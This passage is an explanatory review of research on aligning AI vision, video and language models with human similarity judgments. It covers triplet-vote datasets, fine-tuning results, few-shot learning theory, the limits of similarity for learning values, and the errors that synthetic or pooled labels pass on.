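In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) removed much of this ambiguity by naming the aspect people should judge, such as colour, pose or background. They collected 1.04 million votes on 24,342 triplets of generated images, with about ten aspects per triplet and up to five votes per aspect.

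The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with a randomly chosen person on 58.4% of questions, while two randomly chosen people agreed on 67.5%. Training a smaller open model on the votes reduced this gap of 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Much of the improvement carried over to images from 17 other programs, where the gap fell from 15.8 to 10.0 points.

The true gap is wider, because a model that always made the majority's choice would agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other.

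The trained model also can't fully separate one aspect from the rest. When the aspect was the number of objects and the reference showed two ducks, the model rated other pairs of ducks as more similar to it than pairs of other things. The model may not learn every aspect that people notice, because AI models proposed the list of aspects.

### Social judgments from few answers

Much smaller collections can be enough for a narrower subject. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) collected 49,484 odd-one-out answers from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They trained on 200 of the clips and tested on the other 50.

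Testing on new clips left only about half of the answers usable, with 24,096 for training and 368 for the test. This is consistent with the rest mixing training and test clips, because a random triplet has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of containing training clips alone.

Garcia and Isik adjusted less than 2% of each model's parameters by adding low-rank corrections. For one version of V-JEPA 2.1, a video model with about 86 million parameters, that could still be over a million numbers, far more than the judgments could determine separately. Training still worked because it started from useful vectors and stopped when performance on held-out training judgments peaked.

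Garcia and Isik measured agreement by the squared rank correlation between the model's similarities and people's. It rose from 0.058 to 0.165, with a noise ceiling of 0.213. The best language model, which used written captions of the clips, reached 0.134. When they replaced the human answers with synthetic ones from that language model, the video model reached only 0.123, so the human answers contributed something that the captions didn't.

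The correction also improved results on cartoons in which geometric shapes chase or help one another. With a simple classifier fitted to 400 examples, the model identified the kind of interaction in 81% of new cartoons, compared with 55% without the correction. Its accuracy at recognizing ordinary actions rose from 78% to 80%.

### Do human-like vectors make models better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose a teacher describes a new object through triplet answers, but the learner's similarity space disagrees with the teacher's on some triplets. For the learner, this is equivalent to receiving unreliable answers. If the two spaces disagree on 25% of triplets, the learner needs at least 5.3 times as many answers as it would if they agreed on all of them.

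The argument also predicts a U-shaped relationship between disagreement and performance. A learner that disagrees on 75% of triplets can reverse every answer and do just as well as one that disagrees on 25%. Performance is worst at 50%, where the answers carry no information.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments and found a U-shape in how well the models learned new categories from a few examples. They also tested accuracy on photographs that usually fool such models:

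| Agreement with people on triplets | Average accuracy of five models |
|---|---|
| Highest | 45% |
| Closest to average | 18% |
| Lowest | 30% |

The theory probably doesn't explain why the lowest group beat the middle one. It predicts an upturn only when agreement falls below 50%, and a trained vision model is unlikely to do worse than an unrelated space. The models in the BEiT family all had very low agreement and learned well from few examples, so the upturn may reflect how certain families were trained.

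The extreme groups also make the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all 491 models, after correcting for ImageNet accuracy, the triplet measure of this U-shape correlated only 0.16 with accuracy on the misleading photographs. The link with learning from few examples was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look less like the pictures people had judged.

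AligNet provides better evidence because it changed the models instead of comparing existing ones. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On the misleading photographs, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the benefit may come not from the human answers but from SigLIP's training on captions, which also influences the student models.

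### Similarity is not value

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like similarities help a program learn what people approve of. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and collected human ratings of each for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. At each step, the program chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's rating. It estimated the ratings of other actions from their similarity to those it had tried, using similarities from one of several language models.

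The closer these similarities were to people's, the better the program's chosen actions were rated, and the fewer bad actions it tried while learning. This generally also held for 25 actions it had never tried. The exception was an action's difficulty, which varies from person to person. As one would hope, human-like similarities were also not the best choice when the reward was the number of letters in the description.

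Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. They are not sufficient because we could score every action in a similarity space for how good it is, then reverse all the scores, without changing any distance or triplet answer. A person who approves of theft and one who condemns it could both find stealing candy more like stealing a car than like baking bread. We can't tell them apart from similarity judgments alone, however many we collect. The program learned the difference only because it received ratings.

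### Whose judgments, and whose mistakes

A model trained on pooled answers learns the crowd's similarity space. Suppose 90% of people group some objects by kind and 10% by use. AligNet's probabilities would preserve that split on each question but wouldn't show that the same people make up the 10% every time. A model that must choose one answer would always give the majority's, so the minority would find it consistently wrong.

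*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) reports that training models that predict brain activity on one person's similarity judgments raised their agreement with that person's judgments by 190% on average, compared with 119% after training on the population's. Giving each person their own weights on a shared model would attempt the same thing with fewer resources.

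Synthetic answers add the teacher's mistakes. AligNet's teacher scored 61.7% on THINGS, five points below the ceiling. If the majority's choice is typically 25 points more popular than the teacher's wherever the two differ, the teacher picks the wrong option on about a fifth of questions. At that rate, two million of the 10 million synthetic triplets would have the wrong answer, though the true number is probably lower because triplets drawn from clusters tend to be clearer. These errors follow a pattern, so they don't cancel out as careless human answers do, and training a student on more synthetic answers makes it reproduce the pattern more closely.

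Even a teacher that matched human judgments perfectly would pass on human errors. *HumanDec* (2026) compared training on correct labels with training on the labels that people chose, using pictures from 16 categories. Models trained on people's choices more often predicted the same wrong category that a person picked. Reproducing these errors is useful in a model of human perception, but not in a model that has to recognize poisonous mushrooms.
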